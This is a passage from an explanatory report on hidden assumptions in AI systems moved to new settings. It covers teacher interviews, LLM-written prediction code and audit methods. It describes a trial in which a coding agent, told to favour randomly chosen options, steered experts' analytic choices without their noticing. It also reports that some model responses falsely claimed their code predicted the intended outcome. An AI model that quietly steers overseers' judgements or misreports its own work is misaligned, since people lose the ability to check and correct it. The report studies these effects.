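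This problem was about equally common in all three places, including the country where ChatGPT was made. Failures with local languages and traditions were less evenly spread, with seven of the ten South Africans describing them and none of the Americans. South Africa has twelve official languages, and all except English have little text for training AI. In these interviews, then, weak coverage of local languages and traditions depended most on geography, while a mistaken idea of a good test question could arise anywhere, because a model has as little information about a classroom in Ohio as about one in Limpopo. Ten teachers per place are too few to establish this, and Xiao and colleagues chose people interested in the cultural side of AI rather than a representative sample.

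Activities based on local culture fall in between. A Taiwanese teacher whose class was one-third Indigenous thought ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Doubao could not understand his pupils' culture, because too little about it appears in the data. A South African English teacher got vague suggestions and reworked them using what she knew about how her students were growing up. A clearer prompt helps here only to the extent that the teacher adds the missing knowledge.

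The blocked requests are different again, because they result from a rule that somebody wrote. A stronger model would follow the rule at least as well, and having the teacher reword the requests would not be a proper remedy.

Some teachers avoided much of the rework by switching to tools such as MagicSchool and Mindjoy, whose makers had already adapted them to schools, so each teacher did not have to explain the setting to the model.

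### When the alternative fits worse

A system that fits poorly can still be better than what people would have without it. In the teacher study, a special education teacher in Taiwan had no idea what to write to tell a parent that an autistic child would be moving to another school. ChatGPT suggested taking the child to walk and play at the new school a few times beforehand. She followed the advice, and the child accepted the change more easily than she had expected.

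In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), Björkegren and colleagues analysed 40,350 questions that 469 teachers in Sierra Leone had sent to an AI chatbot over 17 months, and searched for the same questions on the local version of Google. Only 2% of the search results contained material from Sierra Leone. The average web result also used about 3,100 times as much data as a chatbot answer, which is a serious problem where people pay for every megabyte. Other teachers, who did not know the source of each answer, rated the chatbot's answers as more relevant, helpful and correct.

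The chatbot had presumably learned from much the same foreign text that filled the search results. But it could fit that material to the question and send it as a few lines of text, while web pages have fixed content and are often designed for readers with fast connections. Its advantage was therefore partly a smaller use gap and partly a better match with what the teacher wanted. The ratings measure the quality of answers, not whether pupils learned more. They show that the chatbot suited Sierra Leone better than the web did, but not that it suited the country well.

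### Systems that people adapted to a place

Organisations can also adapt the system before users see it. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines eight such systems across seven countries and 18 languages. It draws on interviews in June and July 2025 with ten developers and seven experts in fields such as farming and health. The systems ranged from VetBot, an Indian agricultural assistant with fewer than 500 users, to PROMPTS, a text-message health service that reaches about 350,000 women in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria.

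Their teams adapted models by changing the model itself, for example by training it further on local speech, or by changing only what it received, through written instructions, added examples or lookups in approved documents. Dennison and colleagues found six factors that shaped this work: language, institution, safety, task, user demographics and domain.

Only some of these factors affect the objective. Domain does so most clearly, because it determines what counts as a correct or trustworthy answer, and the teams needed continuing help from experts to define that. Users' age, gender and cultural norms can also change what a good answer is. Language is mostly a matter of coverage. Institutional backing determined whether a system got beyond a pilot, and the task set limits such as how quickly a reply had to arrive, so failures in either would usually be use gaps.

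Dennison and colleagues conclude that people mattered more than technical expertise alone in making the systems safe and effective. Developers and field workers selected the material, adapted it and monitored the results. This fits the experience of the teachers, who did the same work one lesson at a time. The study included only systems that were free, run by non-profit institutions and in active use, so it cannot show how often similar efforts fail. It also did not compare the adapted systems with unadapted ones. Two of the eight systems did not use a general language model. Two of the study's authors had helped to build three of the others, though a colleague with fewer ties to the participants conducted the interviews.

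### Language models as designers

A language model can also pass on assumptions by designing other systems. Analysts increasingly ask one to write the code for a prediction tool, so the model may decide what the tool predicts. Zhang and Coston tested how well 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic do this when past decisions have affected the recorded outcomes, a problem called decision dependency.

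Zhang and Coston used three settings. In child welfare, the tool should predict whether somebody will report a child again within six months if staff do not investigate. In health care, it should predict a patient's costs if the patient does not get a place in a care programme, and in employment, a jobseeker's earnings if the jobseeker does not take a training course. Each request described the task, explained the data columns and included ten example rows. They sent every request 30 times to each model and collected 9,240 responses. They then varied how much explanation the requests included.

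A response passed if its code used one of three methods. The code could train only on people who had not received the intervention. It could train on everybody, with the past decision as an input, and then set that input to "no intervention" when making predictions. Or it could give more weight to untreated people whose type usually received the intervention. In the earlier child welfare example, where staff had helped 80% of type 1 families, each type 1 family that was not helped would count 1 / 0.2 = 5 times. Another language model graded the code without running it, and one of the researchers checked samples of the grades and nearly always agreed on whether the code passed.

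The table shows the share of responses that passed. The older group has six models tested in August 2026, and the newer group has five models available in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

| What the request contained | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the data | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Also a plain account of how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff will use the predictions | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
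| | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Also the exact target, the assumption it needs and the procedure | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without the extra explanation, even the newer models usually wrote code for the wrong target in two of the three settings. They did best on the employment data, which come from a job-training programme that causal inference researchers have studied for decades. Zhang and Coston suspect that this literature was in the models' training data. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, passed in all 30 employment responses but in only 7 of 30 child welfare responses, although the logic is the same. That looks more like recognising a familiar problem than working out what the tool is for.

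Many responses described the problem but left it in the code. When given no extra explanation, the newer models did this in 57% of their responses on child welfare, 40% on health care and 14% on employment. One employment response included code that trained a model on both people who had taken the course and people who hadn't, followed by a warning that the model "does not estimate earnings without training". Such warnings appeared in 63 of the 86 child welfare responses that described the problem without fixing it.

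A warning is better than silence, and the models' response can be defended. Someone who asks for a prediction of new reports has literally asked for that, and a careful human programmer might also deliver it with a note. But the note can get lost when others take over the code, as happened to the caveats in the medical papers that Kernahan and colleagues reviewed. Misleading claims are worse than silence, and with the plain-language explanations, about 8% of the older models' responses made one, nearly always that the code predicted the intended outcome when it did not. The newer models almost never did this.

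Models that were told which procedure to use usually did not mention the assumptions that make it valid. When the request simply prescribed training on untreated people, 21% of the newer models' correct responses and 2% of the older models' named at least one of these assumptions. Most analysts would therefore get correct-looking code without a reminder to check the assumptions.

The 2% figure for health care is probably less bad than it sounds, because fewer than 1% of the patients in those data were in the care programme. Including them would change the forecasts for most people very little, though it could matter for the sickest. A more important weakness is that the target was still cost. The data are a synthetic version of the data behind the health algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs, and a response could pass this test and still have that fault. The experiment covers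 one way of choosing a wrong target, which has a known fix.

### When analysts follow their agent

An expert who reviews the code might catch a wrong target. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, in such work, the agent does the calculations while the expert decides what to measure. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption in a randomised trial.

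*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people with experience in causal analysis evaluated an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative, with help from the coding agent Claude Code. Each analyst had to choose an outcome measure, a method of comparison, which farms to cover and how to weight them, and then recommend whether to extend the programme to all farms or end it. Each of the four choices had two defensible options. Without telling the analysts, the researchers tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would favour, and instructed it to argue honestly for that option.

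An analyst could judge the programme by yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost, and the two measures can give opposite results. Suppose the advice leads a farmer to spend $600 per hectare instead of $500, and the harvest rises from 5,000 to 5,500 kilograms per hectare. Yield per hectare has gone up by 10%, but yield per dollar has fallen from 10 kilograms to about 9.2, a drop of 8%. The right measure depends on the farmers, since one who has to borrow for fertiliser may care far more about yield per dollar.

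Across the four choices, analysts picked the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the outcome measure, they did so 92% of the time, according to Zhang and Coston. When the agent argued against a side analysts had already taken, they switched 60% of the time, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

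The effect on the final recommendation was less certain. The coin toss for that decision shifted it by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin tosses alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Someone who influences the choice of measure can evidently influence the conclusion without arguing for it.

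Following the agent was not a mistake here, because both options were reasonable, and the agent may have improved the work in other respects. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, reports serious flaws in method or code in 6% of analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. If the two groups were comparable, the agent prevented many technical errors but also settled questions that the analysts were supposed to settle. Such work would reassure a reviewer who looks only for errors.

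The trial probably overstates how strongly an ordinary agent steers its users, because the researchers had told this one to take sides. But KIberblick reports that an agent without such instructions still picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If analysts in many countries use the same model, they could end up using the measure it usually picks, whether or not that measure suits the farmers. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that apparent agreement between experts might then reflect one model's assumptions. The trial used a single task with synthetic data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun.

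### Do stronger models infer the setting?

The strongest evidence that better models help comes from the middle rows of Zhang and Coston's results, where the models were given a plain account of the setting. The newer models chose a suitable target in 448 of 450 responses, while the older ones did so in little more than half. An agency still needs somebody to explain when staff will use the predictions and that investigations change what happens to children, but it no longer needs a statistician to write out the formula. The older group also included small, cheap models such as GPT-5 nano, so part of the improvement may reflect model size rather than progress over time.

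The evidence is mixed on whether models infer the setting for themselves. In child welfare, 80% of the newer models' responses recognised without any hint that past decisions had affected the records, but only 23% of the responses acted on it. The models had the relevant knowledge and the data had a column for the decision, so most of these failures came from how the models interpreted the request. Better training could plausibly fix that, for instance by teaching models to ask which outcome the user needs before writing code. In health care, only 42% of responses recognised the problem, so models would first have to get better at recognising it.

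Some of the problems that teachers and users reported have probably also become less severe. The survey in Kenya and Nigeria dates from 2025, the teachers were using the chatbots of that time, and newer models handle many languages better. Stronger models can also pick up clues, such as a price in naira or a reference to a South African exam. But guessing from clues can replace one assumption with another, such as that every Nigerian user is poor or that every teacher in Taiwan wants the same lesson.

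Other facts about a setting are in neither the training text nor the request. A model cannot deduce from a spreadsheet that an agency stopped investigating one kind of report last spring, or what an Indigenous community teaches its children by word of mouth. However capable it becomes, it has to ask or be told. The trial with the farming cooperative suggests that this exchange may not happen by itself. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and in 39% of the choices the analysts neither stated a view nor asked about alternatives. The analysts also had little to tell the agent, because they knew statistics but not farming. Wright (2026) points out in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that experienced farmers or cooperative board members might have been less willing to go along with the agent.

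## How can hidden assumptions be found?

People who know a setting can correct an objective only if somebody asks them the right questions. Methods for finding those questions range from an afternoon's scoring exercise to a months-long trial. Researchers developed several of these methods for other purposes, such as military planning, so their usefulness for transferred AI systems is partly inferred.

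### Scoring the gaps

In a 2003 guide, Heeks turns the gap model into a risk assessment for managers of e-government projects. The analyst compares the design with the current situation on each of the model's seven dimensions and scores the difference from 0 to 10. According to Evangelidis's doctoral thesis (2007), 0 means no change and 10 means radical change. The total, from 0 to 70, falls into one of five bands.

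Other versions, such as the one in the Ghanaian telecentre study, define the scores differently. Heeks also published a second method, simple factor rating, in which 10 is the best score. Anyone who borrows a scoring sheet should check whether its high scores are good or bad.

Adding up the scores causes a bigger problem, because the total can hide a severe gap. Suppose an agency gives a planned system 7 for information, 3 for technology, 5 for processes, 9 for objectives and values, 4 for staffing and skills, 3 for management systems and structures, and 4 for other resources. The total is 35, the same as for a system that scores 5 on every dimension, and on the scale used in Ghana both would fall in the middle band. But the first system has a severe gap in objectives and values, which good technology will not make up for. The agency should therefore look at the highest score as well as the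 total.

An analyst who scores objectives separately can still miss a misspecified one, as with the supermarket's bread orders. Everybody in Ruth's district wants the sickest patient to get the nursing place, so the referral tool could score 1 for objectives. The analyst might catch the fault when scoring information, but only by asking whether a low cost means the same thing in the district as in the city.

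Most researchers apply the method after a project has ended. In *Steering e-Government Projects from Failure to Success*, Lessa, Negash and Belachew used it midway through the introduction of a land records system in an Ethiopian city. The system had made records quicker and simpler to retrieve, but the city had only partly implemented it, and public servants sometimes bypassed it for personal gain. Evidence from four stakeholder groups pointed to more serious gaps in management systems and structures, staffing, and objectives and values than in some of the system's components. Lessa and colleagues used the results to draw up an action plan for the rest of the project, in line with Heeks's advice to revisit people's expectations during implementation. The study is good evidence that managers can get a diagnosis while there is still time to act, but only a follow-up could show whether acting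 on it saved the project.

*Lessons Learned from an e-Government Implementation* (2012), by the same researchers, assesses an Ethiopian project that they considered successful. It reports higher gaps in five of the seven dimensions, including technology, staffing and skills, and objectives and values, and lower gaps only in processes and in management systems and structures. This fits poorly with a method that forecasts failure from the sum of the gaps, although "higher" may only mean higher relative to the other dimensions. Management had a low gap in this project and a serious one in the land records project, so it may matter more than an equal weighting allows, but two projects are too few to establish that. *Assessment of e-government projects*, an article on large projects in India, calls gap analysis useful but "inadequate" for such complex systems and recommends additional analyses,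 including one of the stakeholders on both the supply and the demand side.

### Reading a system for the user it presumes

Akrich, who introduced the idea of inscription, also proposed a way to recover what designers had inscribed. The analyst infers from an object what kind of user its designers imagined, then compares that user with the people who actually use it. One of her examples is a solar lighting kit that French designers made for poorer countries. They gave it non-standard plugs and wires of a fixed length so that nobody could damage it by tampering. They thus assumed that the wires would suit the rooms of the household using the kit. A family that wanted the lamp further away could not buy a longer wire at the local shop.

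The same reading works on software. Brazil's central bank sponsored a website to help the Federal Senate check that an agreement with the International Monetary Fund complied with the constitution. For security, only senators could log in, not their assistants. The rule made sense only if senators looked up documents themselves and knew how to use the site. Evangelidis, citing a study by Joia, reports that 90% of senators tried the website, but they stopped after three months, and not one logged in over about the next three years. Someone who compared the rule with a senator's working day might have foreseen this, though such readings are much easier once the outcome is known.

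An AI objective depends on assumptions about people. Using medical bills to measure need assumes that patients see a doctor when they are ill, and training a sepsis alarm on billing codes assumes that staff notice sepsis. An analyst can look for such assumptions by taking each part of the objective, such as the outcome, labels or threshold, and asking what kind of people there would have to be for it to make sense. This requires no data or access to the model, so a hospital can do it before buying a system if the maker discloses the target. However, the results depend heavily on the analyst, and nobody seems to have measured what share of a system's assumptions this method finds.

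### Load-bearing assumptions and warning signs

A careful reading may produce a hundred assumptions, most of them harmless. Planners can choose between them using assumption-based planning, a method that James Dewar and colleagues developed for the US Army at the research organisation RAND. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a major change of plan, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail while the plan is running. For each assumption that is both, planners choose signposts, which are observable warnings that it is failing. They also choose shaping actions, which help to keep it true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

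A kiosk project that Evangelidis describes illustrates the terms, although it did not use the method. The state of Georgia installed touch-screen information kiosks for the 1996 Olympic Games in Atlanta. They were successful at first and won an award. But the project's budget assumed that private firms would pay for advertising, and too few did. The state had no alternative plan and had abandoned the kiosks by 2002. The assumption about advertising was load-bearing and vulnerable. A suitable signpost would have been the value of advertising contracts signed by a certain date. A shaping action would have been a better marketing plan, and a hedge would have been a budget that worked without advertisers.

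Boston hedged by starting with only a few of its 20 planned kiosks and leaving most of the financial risk with its contractor. When use fell short of expectations, the city replaced the kiosks with ordinary computer terminals indoors.

In an AI system, the assumption that the proxy follows the goal is nearly always load-bearing, because no adjustment to the model will help if it fails. Whether it is vulnerable depends on where the system is used. In Ruth's district, the closure of a rural surgery could make it false within a month. The signpost for this assumption must be measured separately from the proxy. If the surgery closed, the cost forecasts would stay accurate, but the number of seriously ill patients who had not seen a doctor for a year would rise.

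Planners have long used assumption-based planning, but there appear to be no controlled tests of whether those who follow it are surprised less often. It also helps more with sorting assumptions than with thinking of them. One simple way to start finding them is to underline every "will" in a project document, since each one marks a prediction.

### Checking an idea before anyone builds it

When a system is unlikely to work, it is cheapest to find out before anyone writes code. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents seven charts for use at this stage to find mismatches between the performance a team can realistically expect and the performance a task requires.

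The researchers drew on 774 cases: 261 in which AI had done harm, 64 widely used applications such as Siri, and 449 industry case studies. The harmful cases began as 478 incidents, which they reduced by merging similar ones. They left out deliberate misuse, such as fake pornography. After a year of weekly discussions, they identified seven factors that pointed to a high risk of harm and turned each into a three-by-three grid. A team decides where its idea belongs on each grid, and a colour shows how risky that position is. The last column of the table gives examples of how a move could shift a system's position. All of these except the school example are inferences.

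| Matrix | What the team compares | How a move could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Required performance | Expected performance and the minimum needed | A content filter goes from a social network, where moderators review its output, to a school |
| Disparate performance | Expected differences between groups and the importance of avoiding them | The new population includes groups that are rare in the training data |
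| Cost of errors | Expected performance and the severity of mistakes | The nearest specialist is hours away |
| Data quality | Quality of the data and the task's tolerance for poor data | Staff copy records from paper |
| Model unobservables | Importance of missing factors and their effect on performance | Access to a doctor begins to vary |
| Expectation of errors | How often errors will occur and how many the task can tolerate | Users have heard that the system is never wrong |
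| Error detection and mitigation | Ease of noticing errors and the effort of putting them right | Nobody has time to check the output |

The first three matrices contain the main judgement, and the other four help a team fill them in. Sometimes the exercise suggests an easy change. Saxena and colleagues cite earlier research on an image recognition system that labelled female doctors as nurses. Its developers could avoid the problem by using the single label "medical professionals".

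None of the seven matrices includes a direct check of whether the target matches the goal. Saxena and colleagues partly cover this by defining performance as how well a model does a task that meets a human need. Their example is a model that predicts accurately but gives social workers no information relevant to their decisions. By this definition, the health algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need performed badly. A team that measured performance by accuracy, as in the industry's standard test, would have put the same algorithm in a safe square.

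About 28 outside researchers and practitioners commented on the matrices, and Saxena and colleagues applied them to six case studies. They describe this assessment as preliminary. The factors came from known failures, so they should be expected to fit known failures. In a stronger test, teams would rate new ideas and then see which ones caused harm. Because the cases merge incidents, they also cannot show how common each kind of mismatch is.

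### Writing down what each component needs

Assumptions often get lost when one group hands its work to another. Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, interviewed and surveyed people who build systems that use machine learning. They found that data scientists, software engineers and operations staff made incorrect assumptions about one another's parts of the system. They propose machine-readable descriptors that list what each component provides and needs, so that a program can compare the lists and flag any conflict.

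In the Thai clinics, for instance, a descriptor for the eye-screening model could have stated the minimum photo quality and connection speed. Comparing it with a descriptor for each clinic would have shown where the software would work poorly. Descriptors could also hold definitions, so a program could have flagged the difference between OxRec's Swedish and Dutch definitions of employment before anyone entered a case.

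To cover the objective, a descriptor would need a field for where the labels come from and when they can be trusted. With the entry "Need, measured by insurance bills; valid where every ill patient can see a doctor", the clinic in Ruth's district would have known that the labels might not be reliable there. This field would extend the method, and someone would still have to know the labels' source and limits to fill it in.

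In *Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design*, Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni (2026) distinguish explicit assumptions, which developers state, from implicit ones, which are undocumented in a model or its code. Software might extract some of both, but implicit assumptions remain hard to extract automatically. People can establish whether an assumption holds only by testing it.

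One example is a small drone that follows walls through a flat and should stay at least 200 millimetres away from them. It kept hitting the wall, although its developers found no fault in the code. In one incident, the drone's localisation system reported a distance of 210 millimetres when the true distance was 190, so the controller did not turn the drone away. The developers had assumed that the estimates were accurate enough. In this report's terms, the estimated distance was a proxy for the true distance, and the controller met the 200-millimetre requirement on that proxy even though the drone crashed.

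Di Placido and colleagues suggest recording where each assumption came from, under what conditions it holds, how confident people are in it, and what happens if it is false. These would make useful fields in any descriptor, but the proposal is conceptual and rests on this one example.

### Testing what a score really tracks

Data can help check some suspicions about what a tool measures. If a clinic fears that its referral tool is ranking patients by how close they live to a doctor, it can compare how well the score predicts illness with how well it predicts distance. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a statistical test for this kind of question. Discriminant validity, a term from psychology, means that a measure does not capture something it was not intended to measure.

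The analyst names at least one permissible outcome, which is a reasonable stand-in for the goal, and one impermissible outcome, which the score should not be predicting. The test then has four steps:

1. Convert the score into a calibrated probability for each outcome separately, using cases set aside for the purpose.
2. Calculate the loss for each person and outcome. With log loss, this is −ln(q), where q is the probability given to what actually happened.
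3. Subtract the permissible loss from the impermissible one. A positive difference means that the score predicted the permissible outcome better for that person.
4. Test whether the differences are positive overall, by more than chance would explain.

Suppose a law school's score gives a student a 60% chance of above-median grades and a 55% chance of being a woman, and she is a woman who gets above-median grades. The log loss is 0.51 for grades and 0.60 for gender, a difference of 0.09 in the score's favour. If there are several permissible outcomes, the analyst ranks the losses for each person and checks whether the impermissible outcome tends to have the highest loss.

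The test is designed so that a score rarely passes if it predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permissible ones. But failing the test does not prove that a score has this problem, because the sample may have been too small.

Coston tried the test on American law school data. A simple model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether students would get above-median grades in their first year. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best for 2.4%. It did not pass for race, which was the best predicted for 91%. A second version, trained to remove information about race, did not pass either.

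Coston calibrates the score for each outcome so that differences in how common the outcomes are will not distort the comparison, but much of the distortion seems to remain, so the race result needs care. In these data, 93% of students are white. After calibration, a program that has no information about individual students would give each one a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. For a white student, its loss would be 0.07 on race and 0.69 on grades. Race would therefore come out as better predicted than grades for 93% of students, close to the 91% in the experiment.

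This criticism is an inference from the published figures, and it does not rule out a fault in the ordinary model. That model's AUROC, which does not depend on group size, was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades. The criticism matters more for the second version, whose scores correlated with race at only 0.10, down from 0.39. An analyst could reduce the problem by measuring how much the score improves on a blind forecast of each outcome.

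Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates the risk of reoffending, on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The permissible outcome was being arrested again within two years. COMPAS did not pass when the impermissible outcome was being under 25, but most defendants were older, so the blind-forecast problem arises here too. When the impermissible outcome was being Black, COMPAS narrowly missed passing, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025 (0.05 divided by two because there were two tests). Coston treats both results as inconclusive.

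Even if COMPAS had passed the test, it might still have been a poor guide to crime, because new arrests may be a poor proxy for new offences. The test compares only recorded outcomes, and past decisions can distort all of them. For example, law students' grades depend on which school admitted them, and the Florida data leave out defendants who stayed in jail. When a score keeps failing despite plenty of data, Coston recommends reconsidering the choice of target before training more models.

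### Running the system silently

The most direct check is a silent trial, in which the system runs on live data in its new setting but staff do not see its output, so it cannot affect their decisions. Researchers later compare the output with what happened.

At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, Kwong and colleagues ran a silent trial of a model that identifies which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After the team corrected for these changes, the AUROC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of patients. The poor result prompted the search for causes, so nobody had to think of image formats in advance.

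This was a prediction gap, which silent trials are good at exposing. But these trials can expose a misspecified objective only if researchers compare the output with something other than the proxy.

The clinic in Ruth's district would therefore have to measure need directly, including among patients the tool would not refer. Suppose the tool ranks 1,000 patients and would refer 30. If a nurse examines only those 30, she will find that they are ill and may conclude that the tool works. If she also examines 100 of the other 970, chosen at random, and finds that 5 are sicker than the typical patient among the 30, that suggests the tool misses about 970 × 5% ≈ 49 such patients, more than it refers. The sample is small, so the true figure could be between about 16 and 109, but even 16 would be a good reason to question the target.

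A silent trial reveals little about use gaps, because nobody acts on the output. One in Nairobi could have shown that AI Consult's red alerts were usually sound, but not that clinical officers would leave much of the advice unused. Silent trials also take time, and a small clinic may wait years for enough cases of a rare illness.

### An ordered assumption audit

These methods catch different faults, so an organisation about to adopt a transferred system would do well to combine them. The sequence in the table combines parts that each have a source above or in the earlier cases, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

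| Step | Method it draws on | Question for the referral tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the intended goal for each group affected | Gap analysis, repeated for each group | Do the clinic, its funder and remote patients agree on who should get the place? |
| 2. List what the objective takes for granted | Reading for presumed users; descriptors | Who would have to exist for a bill to measure need? |
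| 3. Pick out the assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable | Assumption-based planning; AI Mismatches | Can everybody here see a doctor, and will that last? |
| 4. Test them on existing records | Discriminant validity test | Does the score predict illness better than distance? |
| 5. Run the system silently and measure the goal in a sample | Silent trial | How sick are the patients it would not refer? |
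| 6. Look for obstacles to use | Gap scores, read one by one | Can the nurse reach the patients it picks? |
| 7. Choose warning signs and put a named person in charge of them | Assumption-based planning | Who will notice if the rural surgery closes? |

The goal comes first because every later step compares the system with it. If the groups disagree about the goal, as people in Jordan did about foreign spouses, the organisation has to settle that political question before the technical one.

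After that, steps that need few resources come before those that need more. A small group can finish the first three in a few days, and the fourth uses existing records. If these early steps show that the score follows distance more closely than illness, the clinic can avoid a silent trial of the wrong target. A small organisation that lacks the resources for the later steps will still benefit a good deal from the first three. The steps delay deployment, which matters if the system would help people in the meantime. A system that only sorts paperwork does not need all seven.

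The last step exists because of cases like OxRec, where nobody was responsible for acting on a known weakness.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes parts of such an audit a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 10(4), the data used to train and test such a system must take into account, as far as its purpose requires, the particular features of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use it. The Act presumes that a provider has met this duty if it trained and tested the system on data that reflect that setting.

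The fourth paragraph of Article 10 is a rule against prediction gaps. A company could comply with it by training the referral tool entirely on records from Ruth's district and still sell a tool that passes over Ruth. The second paragraph comes closer to addressing the objective, because it requires providers to deal with their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. A provider that took this seriously would have to write down that it was using cost as a proxy for need.

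Article 27 requires some organisations to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. They must then notify the authority that supervises the market. In similar cases, they may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. That saves work but could carry the provider's assumptions into the new setting, depending on how strictly people read "similar".

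The article applies to the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as deciding who gets public benefits, except critical infrastructure. It does not cover software that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. It also does not explicitly require organisations to check whether the system's target serves the stated purpose, though an organisation that looked closely at who might be harmed could well discover that the target does not.

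Neither article applied to high-risk systems as of December 2026, because the EU had postponed the original start date of 2 August 2026. Both articles now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, and Article 10 also applies to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for systems they already had in use.

### What an audit can miss

Every method except the silent trial requires someone to think of the assumption first. A reader has to notice that a form assumes a certain kind of family, and an analyst has to name the impermissible outcome before testing for it. Even a live trial reveals only what people measure. Di Placido and colleagues point out that what a drone's developers can observe depends on which probes they have installed.

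An organisation can roughly estimate how many assumptions it has missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team lists 20 assumptions, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's assumptions. If it found half of all the assumptions, there are about 15 / 0.5 = 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different ones, so about 5 are still missing. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations, and software engineers have used it to estimate the number of undiscovered faults.

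The calculation works only if the teams search independently. Teams with the same training tend to notice and overlook the same things, so the more alike they are, the more complete their search will appear. If 14 of the 15 items had also been on the first list, the estimated total would be 21 or 22, and the organisation would conclude that it had found nearly everything. Auditors who share the designers' background add to the problem because they are likely to find the design's assumptions as natural as the designers did. Teams that consult the same language model may also overlook the same things, since experts in the farming cooperative trial readily adopted an agent's choices.

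The usual way to find hidden assumptions is to ask local people, but the methods for asking them carry assumptions of their own. Participatory design, in which future users help to shape a system, developed in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, where trade unions gave workers some power to disagree. *"Yours is Better!"* (Dell and colleagues, 2012) tested how frankly people in Bangalore would answer an interviewer. Participants compared two identical pieces of technology and were about two and a half times as likely to prefer the one they believed the interviewer had developed, or about five times as likely when the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator. They preferred the interviewer's version even when it was obviously worse.

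A foreign designer who asks villagers whether a system suits them is especially unlikely to get an honest answer. People in rich countries are polite to interviewers too, though, and the experiment did not compare Bangalore with a city in a rich country. Users may also misdescribe their own work, as the British nurses did with care plans. It may be better to ask people what they see than what they think of the system. The staff of Jordan's stationery shops, for example, could describe the trouble with the online form without judging its design.

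## Should the system change, or the place?

An organisation that finds a design-reality gap has to decide whether to change the system to fit local conditions or change local conditions to fit the system. In his 2002 working paper, Heeks calls the first option design improvisation and the second actuality improvisation. His examples, which include a hospital in Guatemala and firms in Sri Lanka, come from conventional software, but organisations that use AI have the same choice. The clinic in Ruth's district could train its referral tool on a direct measure of need, or the health service could send doctors to the remote villages so that cost would reflect need there as it does in the city. Either change would repair the objective. Sending doctors would cost far more, but they would also treat patients whom the tool never refers.

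Heeks argues that local staff can close gaps more easily when they can divide a design into parts. A modular design supports one function at a time, so a hospital could install patient registration without care planning. An incremental design introduces each function in small steps, for example by storing records first and producing reports later. Small steps let people discover a bad assumption while it is still easy to correct. The American nursing software used in British hospitals could not be divided this way because it depended on care plans. Adaptation also depends on what Heeks calls hybrids, people who understand both the technology and the setting.

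A trained AI model is harder to divide than a hospital package, because nobody can remove one assumption and leave the rest. But developers can keep the parts around the model separate, so that a Thai clinic, for example, could change the rule for ungradable eye photographs without changing the software that grades the others.

### Togo's cash transfers

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, adapted imported technology originally designed to target online advertising, according to Björkegren and Blumenstock (2023) in *Technology for Development*. The government had launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi in April 2020, at first for informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé. It then wanted to reach the poorest people in the countryside, but it had no register of household incomes, and the last census, from 2011, contained no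 information on wealth.

*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the method the researchers developed with the government. They first used satellite-based wealth estimates to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. The national statistics institute then surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers, and the researchers trained a program to predict each subscriber's poverty from phone records. The budget covered 29% of people in the eligible areas, so the aim was to reach the poorest 29%.

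The table shows what share of that group each method would have missed. The national programme is a simulation.

| Method | Rural programme | National programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| The poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Informal occupations, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
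| A proxy means test for every household | not tested | 37% |

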